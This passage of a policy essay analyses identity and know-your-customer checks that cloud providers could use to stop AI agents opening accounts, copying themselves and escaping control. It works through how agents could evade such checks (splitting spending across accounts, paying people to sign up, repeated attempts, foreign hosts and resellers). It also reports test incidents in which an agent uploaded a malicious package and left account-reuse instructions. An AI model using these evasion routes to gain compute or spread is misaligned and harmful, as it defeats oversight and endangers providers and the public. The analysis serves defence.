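| Verification above a threshold | How much one customer uses across all their accounts | Billing records, links between accounts, information from other providers | Urgent large jobs for new customers |

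A ban on signups by software depends on telling software from people, which signup checks do least reliably. Free AI models can get through most reCAPTCHA sessions, and in a rival vendor's test, the best of six detection tools caught only 14.8% of disguised agents. Agents that identify themselves are much easier to catch. Suppose a provider receives signups from 50,000 authorised agents that identify themselves and 500 unauthorised agents disguised as people. If it enforced the ban with the best of those six tools, it would refuse all 50,000 authorised agents and about 74 of the unauthorised ones.

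The ban would also give authorised agents a reason to hide. Their users could fill in the form themselves and hand over the account, which would comply with the ban but leave the agent operating the machines. An unauthorised agent could pay someone to do the same. The ban would mainly help against agents that obey the rules they read, since a notice on the signup page might stop one from opening an account its user hadn't asked for.

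A duty to verify the principal would be more useful, but it requires evidence of both identity and approval. A passport can help establish who the principal is, but it doesn't show that they approved the account, because an agent with access to its user's files might have a scan of the passport. The provider therefore needs to reach the principal through a channel the agent doesn't control. A bank's approval prompt can do this if the agent can't use the phone that receives it, and so can an identity wallet that requires a fingerprint.

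Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, briefly consider an AI agent that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They recommend verifying that anyone who obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity. This would stop an agent without a legal identity. But an agent with money could pay a firm to set up a company, and in the global test of such firms, a customer had to make an average of 12 approaches to get an offer that required no identification.

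A provider would therefore have to find the people behind a company, as the Commerce proposal requires for foreign customers. Even that might not reveal who makes the decisions. If the owner let an AI agent run the company, the provider could correctly verify the owner and still know little about what would happen on its machines.

### Verifying only the largest customers

Egan and Heim's main proposal is to require customers to pass an identity check before their total computing reaches the amount used to train the leading AI models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can calculate this total without looking at a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached it without passing the check would lose access.

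Very few genuine customers would notice the rule. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and customers who spend that much usually negotiate with a sales team, which would want to identify them even without the rule. Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the threshold.

For the same reason, their threshold would be almost useless against an ordinary agent-opened account. An agent that rented a $20-an-hour machine day and night would take about 285 years to spend $50 million. Egan and Heim designed the proposal to monitor the training of powerful models and left the computing needed to run finished ones outside its scope, so this gap isn't a flaw. But an agent trying to keep itself or a copy running needs only enough computing to run a finished model.

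A threshold meant for agents would have to be much lower, perhaps $500 a month. It would cover many more ordinary customers and be easier to avoid. An agent buying $50,000 of computing a month could split it across slightly more than 100 accounts, each just under the limit. At $5 per account, this would add only about 1% to its first month's costs. Looking for groups of similar accounts would be a better defence for the provider, since 100 similar accounts are easier to notice than one.

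Banks have faced similar evasion for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. The United States made structuring a crime, but if an agent has no principal, there is nobody to prosecute. Egan and Heim report that many banks ignored the reporting rule until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Both reporting and evasion then rose sharply.

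The two ideas can be combined. Egan and Heim suggest light identity checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones above their threshold. A law on agents could similarly let anyone with a confirmed contact open an account with a small quota, and require a verified principal before the provider raises the quota. This resembles the graduated access some services already use, except that the law would set the point at which a provider must identify the customer.

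### An agent may need only one account

Most evidence on signup checks concerns people who need accounts in bulk. Suppose the price of an account rises from $0.10 to $5. The cost of 100,000 accounts then rises from $10,000 to $500,000, more than most spammers could afford, but an agent that needs one account pays only $4.90 more.

Fraudsters also compare what an account costs with what it will earn, so even a phone check could have deterred the miners on GitHub. An agent may want an account to finish a task or to host a copy of itself, and neither has to make a profit. The cost then matters only if the agent can't pay it at all, as when Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number.

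Repeated attempts make a single account easier to get. If an agent has a 5% chance of passing a check and makes 50 independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A check that stops 95% of attempts can therefore fail against 92% of persistent agents. This assumes that each agent's attempts are independent. At the other extreme, 5% of agents might have what they need to pass and the rest might have no chance. The share of agents that got through would then stay at 5% however often they tried.

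A service can also limit the number of attempts if it recognises that they come from the same applicant. Suppose ten providers each block an agent after five failures. If they share a blocklist, the agent gets five attempts in total instead of 50.

| Conditions | Chance of at least one account |
|---|---|
| 50 independent attempts | 92% |
| Ten providers, each allowing five attempts, without a shared blocklist | 92% |
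| Ten providers with a shared blocklist, allowing five attempts in total | 23% |
| Any number of attempts, if 5% of agents always pass and the rest never do | 5% |

The blocklist works only if the agent can't cheaply appear as someone new. Providers could list the cards, phone numbers, documents and devices it has used, which would force the agent to replace them. If a complete new set cost $5 and lasted for one attempt, an agent with a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt would need 20 sets on average. It would spend $100 rather than the $5 for a single set, which is still affordable.

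Sharing a list also spreads its mistakes, so a customer whom one provider wrongly blocked could lose access to all ten and would need a way to appeal. Egan and Heim note that US competition law may restrict what rival providers can tell each other, although regulators have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber-threat information would be unlikely to cause concern. They also suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

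### Slowing an agent that copies itself

A check that fails to stop a single account might still stop an agent from spreading. Suppose each copy of the agent makes *n* signup attempts a day, succeeds with probability *q*, and runs for *t* days before the provider closes its account. If it places a new copy in every account it opens, it produces on average

*R* = *nqt*

new copies. If *R* is above one, the number of copies tends to grow. If it is below one, they tend to die out.

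If each copy of an agent attempts two signups a day, with a 5% chance of success each time, and its account lasts 30 days, it produces an average of three more copies. If providers close accounts after five days instead, without improving the signup check, that average falls to half a copy. An agent that started with one account would then obtain an average of two accounts, including the first, before it died out.

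Delay helps for the same reason. If a provider made new customers wait a day before running anything, an agent would spread more slowly and its principal would have more time to notice a confirmation email. AWS already warns that activation can take up to 24 hours, so a short wait isn't unusual. But genuine customers sometimes need a machine immediately, for example to replace one that has failed.

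The calculation is optimistic in treating the chance of success as fixed, because a copy that found a reliable way through a signup form could tell the others. The UK AI Security Institute has already seen an agent leave instructions for reusing its accounts. But each copy has to pay for its own computing, which could stop it sooner than any identity check.

### Foreign hosts, resellers and accounts that already exist

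An agent refused in the United States could apply to a host in another country, or to an American provider's foreign subsidiary, which wouldn't count as a US provider under the Commerce plan. Spammers made a similar move from Chinese to Russian web addresses within weeks. Some companies that commented on the plan warned that its power to restrict foreign customers would cost American providers business.

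This objection is strong for small accounts, because one cheap machine is much like another, but weaker for large amounts of computing. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large AI training run, and say American technology companies own most of them. A rule covering those companies would leave few alternatives for a customer who needed thousands of advanced chips. Egan and Heim still think the United States would need agreements with other countries, because customers and investment could move abroad over time.

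Resellers are a problem even within one country. A reseller opens an account with a large provider and rents the provider's machines to its own customers, whom the provider may never see. The Commerce proposal would treat American resellers as providers with the same duties. It would also require a provider to drop any foreign reseller within 30 days of learning that the reseller had failed to check its customers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security couldn't estimate how many foreign resellers there are, since only the providers know. A reseller that earns money from every new customer also has less incentive to check them closely.

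An agent that already controls an account doesn't need to sign up. It might use its own user's account, steal the password to someone else's, or find an account that another agent left behind. The 2021 order partly covers this because it calls for rules on maintaining existing accounts as well as opening new ones. Denmark's domain registry also checked its existing customers. But a second identity check wouldn't reveal an agent using a genuine customer's account unless the provider also asked the customer to confirm what the agent was doing.

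Some researchers, criminals and enthusiasts will want to help an agent, and they could pass every check and then give it full control of the account. No signup duty can prevent this, because the account has a real principal who approved it. A duty to verify the principal at least establishes who that person is.

### Finding the person responsible

Tracing customers and keeping agents out are separate aims, and a check can achieve one without the other. The 2021 order was largely about tracing. It called for records of how customers paid and when they connected, so that investigators could follow attackers who kept changing machines. The 2024 proposal would require providers to keep their records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account.

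These records are most useful if the principal is honest. When Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, Anthropic would presumably have stopped it immediately if anyone had called, but PyPI had no way to know that the account belonged to an Anthropic test. A duty to verify the principal would have forced the agent either to involve Anthropic or to find a false principal. For accidents like this one, a phone number that somebody answers may be more useful than an identity document.

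If the principal is dishonest, the name on an account is useful only if it is the right one. A stolen identity leads investigators to another victim, while someone hired to sign up in their own name can at least say who paid them. Even an account in a false name leaves payment details and network addresses, which can connect it to other accounts or to the machine where the agent was running.

Tracing usually comes too late to prevent the first harm. The package on PyPI did its damage in about an hour, far less time than police would need to obtain a customer's records. Tracing can still prevent further harm if it leads to the person who started the agent. But finding that person won't stop an agent that no longer depends on anyone, and the provider's quickest remedy is then to close the account.

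### People without papers, and records that leak

Identity checks would exclude some genuine customers. At the error rate of the best product in the US government's trial, checking everyone in the earlier example would wrongly turn away 102,900 people. If the provider had to check only the 5% who wanted more than a small quota, it would wrongly reject about 5,100, who could still keep their small accounts.

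The Commerce proposal would require verification only for foreigners. The main US government tests of document checks used American identity cards, so the rule would apply to the people for whom error rates are least known.

The proposal does require providers to plan for customers who can't produce the requested documents. Providers could accept other evidence, such as information from a bank, and would have to offer redress to genuine customers who failed the check. This would help some people, but those without an identity document may not have a bank account either. A fraudster could also claim to have no documents to get the alternative check, so a provider would have to make it about as strict as the main one or give customers who use it a lower quota.

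Providers would also have to report each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and what they did next. That would give regulators a count of the people the rule might be excluding. Regulators couldn't tell from the count how many of those people were genuine, and it would leave out anyone who gave up when asked for a passport.

Stored identity records create a risk for customers who pass the checks. A thief who stole their passport pictures and selfies could use them to apply for accounts elsewhere, and customers can't replace their face the way they can replace a stolen card within days. A leak at one provider could therefore make identity checks less reliable at the others.

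How much a thief could take depends on what providers keep and for how long. Suppose a provider verifies a million new customers a year and the average account lasts three years. The provider will hold about five million sets of documents at any time if it keeps them until two years after each account closes, but only about 82,000 if it deletes the pictures 30 days after checking them.

The proposal allows this, because it requires a description of the evidence a customer provided and of the result, but not a copy of the document. It also omits the national identification numbers listed in the 2021 order, because the department considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. A provider could keep even fewer records by accepting a signed statement from a bank or an identity wallet that had already checked the customer. Investigators would then have to ask the bank for the details,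 which takes longer, but the cloud provider would hold no passport pictures that could leak.
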